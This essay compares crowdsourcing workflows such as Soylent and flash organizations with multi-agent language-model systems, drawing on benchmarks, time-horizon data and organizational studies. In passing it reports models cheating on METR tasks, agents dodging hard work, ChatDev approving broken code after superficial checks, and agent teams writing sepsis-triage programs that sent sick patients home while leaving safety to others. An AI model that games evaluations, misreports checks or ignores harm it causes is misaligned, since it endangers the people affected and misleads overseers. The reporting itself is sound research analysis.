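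The team solved the problem by having one call make a suggestion and another compare it with the earlier ones without seeing the story. Checks like this removed nearly half of the suggestions, so much of the work was wasted. Half of the single-prompt suggestions were to add events to the plot, compared with 30% of the workflow's. The workflow's suggestions also covered ten types instead of five, though there were twice as many suggestions.

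### Whether the strategies carry over

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing strategies transfer directly to models, but the tactics often have to change. Their three rebuilt workflows are consistent with this. Seeking varied answers was useful with both people and the model, but asking several people was enough to get them, while the model needed different prompts and a filter.

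*On replacing humans with human simulators* (2025) compares two versions of an interactive system, one run by crowd workers and the other by a language model, and reaches a similar conclusion. Both versions had problems with speech recognition and with conversations being cut off. But each had difficulties that were rare in the other, and replacing the workers with the model required specific adjustments.

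The conclusion about strategies is too general. Companies also check work, seek different opinions and explain the purpose of a task, so if those are the lessons that transfer, they support the firm comparison just as well as the crowd comparison. Crowdsourcing was distinctive in its tactics, such as Soylent's two-worker threshold for marking a passage, and those tactics had to change. The strategies also came from papers on both crowds and chains, so it isn't surprising that they apply to both.

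The rebuilds mainly compare crowd-style designs with a single prompt, and never with another way of organizing several instances. For Cascade, this meant comparing thousands of calls with one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with multi-agent systems using the same number of thinking tokens, on questions that require several linked steps, and the single agent did better. A fairer test of Cascade would have let the model in the single-prompt condition check its list and try again.

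### Findings that may have expired

Both text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo are very old by 2026 standards. The team expected some of their advice to go out of date, and said that context limits and the need for very simple subtasks should be retested.

Context length is mostly no longer a hard limit for jobs of this size. At first, gpt-3.5-turbo could handle only about 4,000 tokens, including its answer, while Anthropic's research agents could handle 200,000 in 2025. A current model can read a whole short story before revising a scene, which should prevent some of the repeated revelations. But models can still lose focus on long inputs, a problem that *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) calls "context rot". Dividing a job may therefore still help when the material is long, even if it all fits in the model's context.

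Formatting is also much less of a problem, because many providers now let developers restrict a model's output to a fixed form, such as a list of numbers. Someone rebuilding Soylent could number the sentences and accept only those numbers as output, which would serve part of the purpose the mouse served for crowd workers. Checking that a quotation hasn't changed takes very little computation, so there is little reason to remove the check even if it rarely finds an error.

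Better models also improve the results of a single prompt, so the advantage of the rebuilt workflows could have shrunk. A current model would very likely return all 100 nouns in one call, so completeness would no longer be a reason to make 18,900 calls. A single call may still fail with thousands of items, as one did with the 4,096 records to be cleaned.

Language-model workflows probably still need a final check, but its form has changed. Draft-verify-revise pipelines are relatively common in 2026, according to the study of them. One instance writes a draft, another criticizes it, and a third revises it. The critic can be wrong, so the pipeline depends on the third instance recognizing which criticisms to accept. In Soylent, the last step was a vote counted by software, so no single worker had to settle a disagreement.

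Low variety has a more lasting cause. Copies of one model share the same weights, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues add that models tend to reproduce majority views from their training data. They observed the low variety but didn't measure it, though the later research on correlated errors supports their observation.

Varying the prompts may help more with stories than it did with mathematics, where it made no clear difference. A mathematics problem has one right answer, so a different approach helps only if it reaches that answer more often. A writer revising a story can use any suggestion that is new and good. Five copies of a current model could each read the whole balloon story, but given the same prompt, several may still suggest the same twist.

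## How much one worker can do and what splitting costs

Crowdsourcing researchers cut jobs into very small pieces because workers gave each task only a few minutes and the requester didn't know how skilled they were. Neither reason applies well to a current language model. One instance can finish tasks that take a person hours, and a designer who has tested a model knows roughly how good every copy is. Dividing a job also adds work, because each piece needs a briefing and someone has to fit the results together. That extra work is harder to justify the more one instance can reliably do by itself.

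### How long a task one instance can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with *time horizons*. It gives a model a large set of software tasks and times skilled, paid people on most of them. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean the agent works for ten hours.

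The horizons grew quickly in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

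The exact number of hours is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but most of the human times for the new set are estimates. Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success.

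Estimated time horizons also depend on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of handling errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A ten-hour horizon could therefore be as short as about 4 hours or as long as 23. Even 4 hours is far more work than a requester could expect from a crowd worker for a few cents.

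METR's tasks suit a worker without memory because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. The tasks are much like well-written crowd tasks, but far longer.

Agents do worse on the work that companies give them. At OpenAI, they finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming jobs on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at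 real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of research task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Faisal reports about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible or badly described, which would lower the success rate at every length.

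Nine to 16 minutes is close to the ten-minute turns in Ought's programming relay. Cutting the agents' work into pieces that small would help if they failed because the tasks were long, but it would probably make things worse if they failed because they lacked information about the project, since each instance would have even less.

Very small pieces of work may be no easier than somewhat larger ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Fithian compared separate tasks, not pieces of one task, but the result suggests that a designer gains little by cutting a half-hour job into three-minute ones.

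### What a handover costs

Suppose a job has *m* parts, each of which succeeds with probability *q*. Between one part and the next there is a handover, which passes on everything necessary with probability *h*. If every part and every handover has to go right, and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

*q*^*m* × *h*^(*m* − 1)

If a job has ten parts, with *q* = 0.98 and *h* = 0.99, the parts all succeed 81.7% of the time and the nine handovers all succeed 91.4% of the time, so the job succeeds about 75% of the time. These figures are hypothetical. At these rates, splitting the job is worse than giving it to one worker who succeeds 80% of the time, but far better than giving it to one who succeeds 30% of the time.

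The advantage over the weaker worker depends on short tasks making that worker more reliable. If the risk of failure is the same in every tenth of the job, a worker who completes the whole job 80% of the time gets each tenth right 97.8% of the time. That is almost the same as the 98% in the example, so splitting the job gains little and risks a bad handover. For a worker who completes the job 30% of the time, the figure would be only 88.7%. To reach 98%, that worker has to do much better on a short task than on the same stretch of a long one.

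Splitting a job could well help a crowd worker who would give up on a whole page but would write one good paragraph, and it could also help a model that loses track of details in a long input. But if the worker fails because one part is too hard, splitting the job doesn't make that part easier.

A job with many handovers is much more likely to fail. If it has 100 parts and each handover still works 99% of the time, the job succeeds only 37% of the time, even if every part is perfect. MAKER got through a million steps because each handover was just a short description of the puzzle, and the instances had already voted on that description.

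Checks between the parts can change the result a lot. In the table, a check catches 80% of failed parts and never rejects good work, and another instance gets one attempt at each rejected part.

| Ten parts, *q* = 0.98, *h* = 0.99 (illustrative) | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| No checks | 75% |
| Checks on the parts, with independent second attempts | 87% |
| The same checks, but half of the failures would happen again on any attempt | 81% |
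| Checks on the parts and the handovers, with independent second attempts | 94% |

With checks, the divided job can succeed more often than the worker who succeeds 80% of the time. But a second attempt by a copy of the same model may repeat the failure, which would remove most of the advantage. In METR's tests on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

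A single agent can benefit from checks too. More than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. So an agent may complete a day's work only because somebody corrected it along the way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's "research intern" as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

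### One agent against several

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on 3,302 questions from ten tests, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Every system used GPT-4.1 and the same tools, answered each question three times, and was scored the same way. The single agent could take up to 15 steps and send web searches to a helper. The other systems could run this agent several times, so they all had the same limits on steps but not on tokens.

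The researchers also ran each system once on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require several steps of searching, reading files and using tools.

| System | Ten tests: correct | Ten tests: tokens | GAIA: correct | GAIA: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 | 37.6% | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 | 36.4% | 3.42 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 | 38.2% | 4.10 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 | 37.0% | 0.90 |
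| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 | 46.7% | 0.72 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 | 39.4% | 1.02 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 | 35.8% | 0.83 |

(Token use is relative to the single agent.)

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' prompts, beat the single agent on the ten tests. It got about 100 more questions right in each run, but about 65 of those came from one test, a collection of reasoning puzzles called BBH. Without BBH, EvoAgent's lead falls from 3 points to about 1.2.

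Jarvis plans a task, chooses a model for each part, carries out the parts and writes the response. Whether it did better than the single agent depended on the tasks. On the ten tests it scored 7 points below the single agent, but on GAIA it scored 9 points higher and used fewer tokens. It may have done better on GAIA because those tasks have more distinct steps to plan. But luck could also explain much of the lead, which was 15 tasks in a single run by the best of six systems.

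Discussion among agents sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. In ChatEval, several agents discuss a question before the system gives a final answer. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final one on 371 school arithmetic problems from one run. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers but made 36 right answers wrong. On a test of following exact instructions, however, ChatEval raised the score from 63% to 85%, perhaps because one agent can notice a requirement that another missed.

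An earlier study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared a single agent with four kinds of team on four sets of tasks. It used models from three companies and gave teams and single agents the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could look into different aspects of a company separately, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than the single agent. On planning in a Minecraft-like game, where each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

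They also found that teams tended to help little or do harm once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This fits the illustrative model, in which dividing the job helps a weak worker and hurts a strong one. The 45% figure comes from four sets of tasks and 2025 models, so it isn't a general threshold. If the pattern holds, though, the range of jobs worth dividing should shrink as models improve.

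### Parallel search, fresh context and extra computation

When a team does beat a single agent, there are at least three possible reasons. The agents can search in several directions at once, each can start with a short and relevant input, or the team may have used more computation. A comparison between a team and one agent usually doesn't separate these effects.

In Anthropic's research system, a team of agents did much better than a single agent, but it also used nearly four times as many tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained about 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from doing more searching rather than from splitting the work among agents.

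A single agent might not have been able to use four times as many tokens well, because its context window would have filled up with search results. Splitting the search made it possible to use more tokens. Teams lose this advantage when there is little to look up, as in the multi-step reasoning questions mentioned earlier.

The simplest way to use extra computation is to make more attempts. If an agent solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. But GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest a much lower limit, because if it always fails on a third of the tasks, it can't solve more than two thirds however many attempts it makes.

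The benefit of fresh context is clearest when the input is large. APWA cleaned 512 records far more accurately than a single call did, most likely because each of its calls had a short input, since the job didn't require different points of view. A single agent can get the same benefit by working through the records in batches and clearing its context after each one. Running the batches in parallel only makes the work faster.

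Shorter inputs can also save tokens. Suppose a job has ten parts, and each adds 10,000 tokens to the record. An agent that makes one call per part and rereads the whole record each time reads 450,000 tokens. Ten new instances with a 5,000-token briefing each would read 50,000. Many providers charge less for text the model has just read, so splitting the job saves less money than these figures suggest. If every instance needs the full record, it saves nothing. A similar effect may explain why Jarvis and CAMEL used about a third as many tokens as the single agent on the ten tests.

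The most dependable benefit of splitting work is speed. Anthropic reports that running searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But the steps that have to happen in order limit the speedup. If planning the job and writing the final report take a fifth of one agent's total time, even a thousand agents can't finish the job more than five times as fast.

### Runs with hundreds of agents

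Some projects in 2026 used far more agents than these comparisons did. They had no single-agent version to compare with, so they can't show how much dividing the work helped. But their designers described how they divided it and what happened when it didn't divide easily.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones. Without an orchestrator, each agent chose a problem, wrote a short file to tell the others it had taken it, and worked on it until it was done.

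This went well as long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could fix a different one. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, a very large program, and all of them ran into the same bug. Each one fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this with GCC, an existing compiler known to work. GCC compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest, so different agents met different bugs. This turned one large task back into many small ones, but it required a finished compiler that already did the same job.

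Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, ran hundreds of agents for close to a week to build a web browser. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code, according to Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), though the line count is a poor measure of the browser's quality. In an earlier attempt, agents of equal rank had chosen their own work from a shared file. They avoided the difficult tasks and spent so much time waiting for one another that 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then had some agents plan the tasks and others carry them out without coordinating among themselves.

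The workers in Cursor's second design were in much the same position as crowd workers, except that their tasks were far larger than microtasks. In Cursor's first design, agents avoided hard problems, much as Turkomatic's workers passed unappealing subtasks to others.

With thousands of agents, handing out the work becomes a problem. Rose and colleagues argue that an orchestrator that tracks every agent and passes on every message can manage only tens or hundreds of agents. APWA's manager avoided this limit by using its subtask template and keeping only a compact record of the workers' progress. It could also send simple subtasks, such as summarizing one passage, to a single model call instead of a full agent, which let the system process 10 to 100 times as many subtasks in the same time.

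### Which tasks still resemble crowd work

Crowdsourcing and model agents match most closely when the work is a large collection of separate items. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Mechanical Turk was good at this kind of work, and model instances are too. However, the sensible unit of work is now usually a whole item. If one instance can check an entire patient record, there is no reason to split the record among six.

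It is also still worth splitting a search when one success is enough and somebody can recognize it. For example, agents can divide up 50 files to look for a bug, because a test can confirm the fix and the agents don't need to know what the others have ruled out. Rose and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of parallel work, in which many workers get nearly the same task to cover more possibilities. Crowd workers did something similar when they each tried to read the same blurred passage.

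Work in which each step depends on what the last one revealed is poorly suited to splitting. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. Ought's relay, in which 41 people worked one after another, failed at this kind of work. A single agent with a long context window can now do much of it, and dividing it among fresh instances would recreate the relay's difficulties.

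It is harder to say how much one model can do on tasks that depend mainly on judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models were still "borderline above the bar", though, while the best models a year earlier were clearly below it. Dividing such a task wouldn't obviously help, because someone with good judgment would still have to decide which parts a useful test needs.

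The one-page guide to buying a used bicycle no longer needs to be split up, because one instance could check the listings, write all three sections and notice that the cheapest bikes have had their serial numbers filed off. If the requester wanted the same guide for 200 cities, it would make sense to start one instance for each city.

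## Fixed workflows compared with roles and managers

An app for ambulance crews is harder to divide into parts than a set of bicycle guides, because it takes several kinds of skill and nobody can list all the parts at the start. Companies handle such jobs by letting managers change the plan and by making particular people responsible for particular results. Some researchers who had built crowdsourcing workflows came to think that crowds needed both.

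### Why researchers turned against fixed workflows

Bernstein (2017), who had led the work on Soylent, argued in a set of slides that crowdsourcing's main strength, dividing a goal into parts beforehand, also limits it. The division lets large numbers of strangers contribute but rules out goals that nobody can divide beforehand. Bernstein proposed structuring crowds like organizations instead of algorithms.

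In the same year, Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine published *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, a close study of six small teams of online experts building web applications. The workflows helped workers coordinate but often prevented them from changing the plan when it stopped making sense. 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a page of reading notes on this research, describes workers who saw a better option and couldn't take it. Each step was designed for one person working alone, so workers focused on their own steps and lost sight of the product.

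According to 1Cademy's *Workflows Make it Difficult to Respond to Contingencies*, if someone early in a workflow dropped out, everyone after them had to wait for a replacement. People on different steps also seldom talked while they worked, so a designer could easily make a choice that didn't suit the later steps.

Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine concluded that fixed workflows may never be able to handle complex work, however well designed they are. According to research on organizations, any sufficiently complex goal requires people to adapt their plans as they go, and a fixed workflow hinders this. The designer can add branches, such as a return to the drawing stage if users dislike the first version, but only for problems that somebody has foreseen.

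Six teams doing one kind of work can show how workflows hinder a team, but not how often. The conclusion also applies only to fixed workflows, and a workflow that a manager or a program could rewrite during the job might not fail.

### Flash teams

The same research group had earlier tried to improve workflows by hiring better workers. Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014), in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, recruited designers, programmers and other specialists from oDesk, an online market for freelancers. A flash team was a sequence of tasks, each with a required skill, a target time, and a defined input and output. Software called Foundry notified workers when their task was ready to start and alerted them if an earlier task was running late.

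This was still a workflow, though less rigid than CrowdForge's. A task could grow from one programmer to three, and a later task could begin on partial results. Flash teams made a short animated film, an online course platform with three lessons, and three prototype web applications based on rough sketches. Nine teams working together built the course platform, which cost $3,801.

For each task, the requester named a "directly responsible individual", who coordinated the others and made sure the work was good and on time. Retelny and colleagues added this role to prevent diffusion of responsibility, which happens when each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Social psychologists had studied it since the 1960s, when experiments showed that people were slower to help in an emergency if they thought others were present.

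The group then ran an experiment with 22 experts in six teams. Each team had to turn a sketch into a working web application for planning parties. Three teams followed a flash team workflow. The other three had the same chat and file-sharing tools but made their own plans.

| Team | Total working time | Time from start to finish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow 1 | 11 h 2 min | 17 h 16 min | $212 |
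| Workflow 2 | 13 h 52 min | 24 h 10 min | $365 |
| Workflow 3 | 14 h 13 min | 23 h 51 min | $216 |
| Self-managed 1 | 14 h 30 min | 37 h 3 min | $322 |
| Self-managed 2 | 29 h 20 min | 12 h 24 min | $613 |
| Self-managed 3 | 27 h 30 min | 37 h 1 min | $431 |

The workflow teams averaged about 13 hours of work and the self-managed teams almost 24. The difference has a p-value of .05, the lowest possible for the test with three teams on each side. Self-managed workers often invented things to do while they waited for a colleague, much like Soylent's Eager Beavers. The self-managed teams also went through fewer rounds of testing and revision. All six applications were good enough, but the paper doesn't compare their quality beyond that.

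One self-managed team put in more work than any other team and still finished first. It was probably the team whose members all worked together in the chat, which took more work but produced a good result. Another self-managed team needed only 17 minutes more work than the slowest workflow team. How well a team did without a workflow depended largely on whether a member happened to be good at managing projects.

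The one controlled experiment in this line of research favored a fixed workflow. It is weak evidence against the firm comparison, because none of the teams had an appointed manager, and Retelny and colleagues say flash teams should be tested against teams that have one. Designing a small web application also follows a well-known sequence of steps, so the researchers could write a sensible plan before anyone started.

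### Flash organizations

*Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) mentions only briefly that flash teams "kept failing" when the group tried them on more open-ended goals, because nobody could fully divide the goals beforehand. These failures led to a new design in which freelancers filled roles in a hierarchy, with team leads under an overall leader, and anyone could propose changes to the hierarchy.

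The procedure for changes came from version control, the method programmers use to edit shared code without overwriting each other's work. A worker copied the current structure, including its roles, teams and tasks, and edited the copy. The person one level up reviewed the changes and accepted or rejected them. Foundry then merged the accepted changes into the real structure, notified the people affected, and advertised any new role. It filled roles automatically from lists of freelancers who had already passed a test, in a median of 14 minutes.

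These workers had no shared history, which companies normally rely on. Valentine and colleagues took their solution from film crews and disaster response teams. A camera operator and a sound technician who have never met can work together on the first day because each knows what the other's job involves. Knowing each other's roles gives them some of what they would otherwise learn about each other over months.

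Three leaders from outside the research group each had six weeks and a budget.

| Organization | What it made | Cost | Changes to the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMS Trauma Report | A tablet app and website for ambulance crews to report injuries on the way to the hospital | $46,191 | 335 |
| True Story | A storytelling card game with a mobile app | $6,650 | 113 |
| Enterprise Workshop Planning Portal | A website for the consulting firm Accenture to plan client workshops | $36,604 | 118 |

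The three organizations employed 93 freelancers for a total of 3,261 hours. All three finished on time, and outside experts judged that each product met its goal and was of at least average quality. Each organization's structure changed a median of four times a day.

Many of these changes would have been hard to foresee. Tests of the ambulance app showed that it didn't suit severe injuries, which led to 15 new tasks. Its leader also began to worry about medical privacy law, couldn't find a freelancer who knew it, and hired a security engineer in Cairo to learn it. The True Story team hired 12 poets to write verses for its cards, then realized the tone should be consistent and added a poet to revise them all. At the planning portal, a programmer who struggled to plan went back to programming. A designer there had disappointed the leader with his drawings but was good at leading, so he became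 a team lead.

Team leads, in the middle of the hierarchy, proposed 68% of the changes to the plan. The paper's text attributes 9% to the overall leaders and 22% to ordinary workers, but its breakdown by organization implies the reverse. By that breakdown, ordinary workers proposed fewer than one change in ten, and none on the ambulance app. Team leads were probably close enough to the work to notice problems and familiar enough with the plan to suggest fixes.

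The organizations had no comparison group, so a few freelancers working closely together might have built the same ambulance app for less than $46,191. Some workers also felt that their leaders should have planned more and made fewer changes. When the remaining work was mostly fixing bugs, people stopped updating the task list and claimed bugs as they found them, as the agents that wrote the C compiler did. Valentine and colleagues showed that a crowd organized this way could do open-ended work, which was all they set out to show.

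### Model instances with job titles

In 2023, two well-known systems gave model instances the roles of staff at a software company. In ChatDev, instances with roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester exchanged messages in pairs to design, code and test a program. In MetaGPT, a product manager wrote the requirements, an architect turned them into a design, and engineers wrote the code. Each role passed a standard document to the next.

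MetaGPT and ChatDev gave their agents company job titles but largely worked as fixed workflows. The MetaGPT paper describes its system as an assembly line. ChatDev's chief executive couldn't hire a security engineer or replace a weak team lead. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine's criticism therefore applies to these systems about as well as it does to crowdsourcing, and the systems' failures aren't strong evidence against managers who can change the plan.

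Roles did seem to matter in ChatDev. When its designers removed the roles from the instances' prompts, performance dropped more than when they removed any other part they tested. They explained that a programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces wrote programs with windows and buttons, while one without a role wrote programs that ran from a command line. The role was partly an instruction about the product, which a designer could have given without a job title.

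Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) suggests that techniques for managing people may also work on agents, because developers train models on human feedback and base agent teams on human ones. A short job title may convey a lot to a model, because its training data contains many descriptions of what, for example, a product manager does. Two instances can then predict what each other will do from their titles, as members of a film crew can. But when all the instances share the same weights, a title gives an instance no expertise that the others lack.

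Cemri and colleagues studied how such systems go wrong in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), the source of the 36% figure mentioned earlier. They examined records from several systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, and identified 14 types of failure in three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores the requirements or its role, repeats finished steps, or doesn't recognize when to stop |
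| Misalignment between agents | An agent doesn't ask about an unclear request, keeps useful information to itself, or ignores what another agent told it |
| Verification | The system stops too early, checks too little, or checks incorrectly |

In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes made decisions that belonged to the chief executive. The system also approved a chess program that didn't handle the rules properly, after superficial checks such as whether the code compiled. Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how people organize the agents, so better models alone won't prevent them. Clearer role descriptions helped ChatDev somewhat, but many failures remained.

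The taxonomy is useful for diagnosing a broken system, but it doesn't show whether fixed workflows work better than roles and managers. Crowd workers in Turkomatic, who had no job titles, also misread tasks and left out information. The frequency of each failure has probably changed too, since the models in the study are now old.

### Agents that leave safety to someone else

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at behaving as their developers intended. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. Every member of a team ran on the same Claude model weights and got its role from its instructions, so the study is a good test of what a role can do on its own.

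In the main task, agents wrote a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The goals in the instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. An average of $1,000 pays for treating at most 14 patients, which is half the number of sepsis cases. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to $1,445 even if the program never treats a patient without sepsis. So the agents had to decide how far to favor one goal over the other.

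The ordinary team had a project manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the work into eight parts and assigned one to each programmer. The programmers could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the share a single agent's program caught. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

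Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility. A programmer who owns one part may never run the whole program, or may see it sending sick patients home and think that is someone else's problem. They had a model read the record of each run and note whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much better each arrangement did than the ordinary team, before and after accounting for those three behaviors. If the behaviors explain an improvement, accounting for them should remove most of it.

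| Arrangement | Improvement over the ordinary team in cases caught (percentage points) | Improvement left after accounting for the three behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. Teams with a lead tested, noticed and fixed problems much as a single agent did. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, seems to have made the programmers more cautious within their own parts, but it didn't lead to more testing. Only the lead and the document together worked reliably across all five models.

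Several other sensible arrangements did little. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably help, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. Reviewing each part separately didn't eliminate the gap either, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Soylent's separate votes on each passage had a similar weakness.

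The ordinary team already had a manager, so having one wasn't enough. That manager could read the code but had no tools for editing it, and its instructions didn't require it to test the finished program. The improvement came from giving one agent both the duty to check the whole program and the ability to change it. Flash teams used a narrower version of this idea in 2014, making one person responsible for each task.

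The evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence that a safety lead helps. The model that labeled the records had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The study also treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, which is easy to accept for fatal infections but more debatable for some business decisions.

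Better models didn't consistently do better or worse in teams. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news task (3 points). So a company that has tested a model alone, or in a team on one kind of work, can't assume that a team will behave well on other kinds of work. All five models came from Anthropic, and models from other companies may respond differently.

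### How much the two comparisons overlap

Someone who favors the crowd comparison could accept all these results and still deny that agents need to be organized like employees. They could argue that a role is just a convenient way to write an instruction. The safety lead was a few sentences in a prompt, and a crowdsourcing designer might describe it as one more workflow step, in which a worker tests the assembled program and can edit any part of it.

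This is mostly right about how the software works. But a step in a typical crowd workflow specifies exactly what to check, while the safety lead had to work out what might be dangerous and what to do about it. That judgment is a large part of what distinguishes a job from a microtask, even if both start as text in a prompt.

An orchestrator can also rewrite a workflow while the job is running, which answers the main objection to fixed workflows. Requesters using Turkomatic already did this by hand when they corrected its plans during development. 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* lists other remedies, such as a panic button for workers who think the task needs changing and a way to send work back to an earlier stage. It also suggests hiring project managers to respond.

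These remedies are easy to build for model instances. The output format can include a field for reporting problems with the plan, which the worker who noticed filed-off serial numbers while researching bicycle prices could have used. If a worker drops out, the orchestrator can start another instance immediately.

The orchestrator still has to recognize which reports should change the plan. In flash organizations, team leads did most of this, and the overall leaders proposed less than a quarter of the changes. An orchestrator can read far more of its workers' output than a human leader could, so it may not need team leads on a medium-sized job. On a very large one, the reports would not fit in its context window, and it would need other instances to read and filter them, which would amount to a layer of middle managers.

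A workflow that a program keeps revising is hard to distinguish from an organization whose structure is stored as data. Foundry managed both flash teams and flash organizations, and changing an organization meant editing a file that software could read.

The two approaches also have common roots. CrowdForge's designers drew on Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston's coordination theory, which covers both people and computers. It describes coordination as managing the dependencies between activities. For example, one activity may need another's output, or two may compete for the same worker. Kittur and colleagues describe several ways to decide who does what, including a market, a manager's decision, or first come, first served. Mechanical Turk let workers pick from the tasks on offer, while an orchestrator assigns work as a manager would.

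Kittur and colleagues wanted crowd work to combine ideas from computing and from organizations, and they listed hierarchy and reputation among twelve areas for research. They also warned that dividing work into smaller and smaller pieces could revive Taylorism, the early 20th-century practice of breaking factory jobs into simple, closely timed motions. A fixed workflow therefore already resembles one kind of company, a factory. Much of the disagreement is over whether a team of agents should be organized that way or with roles and managers, like a film crew.

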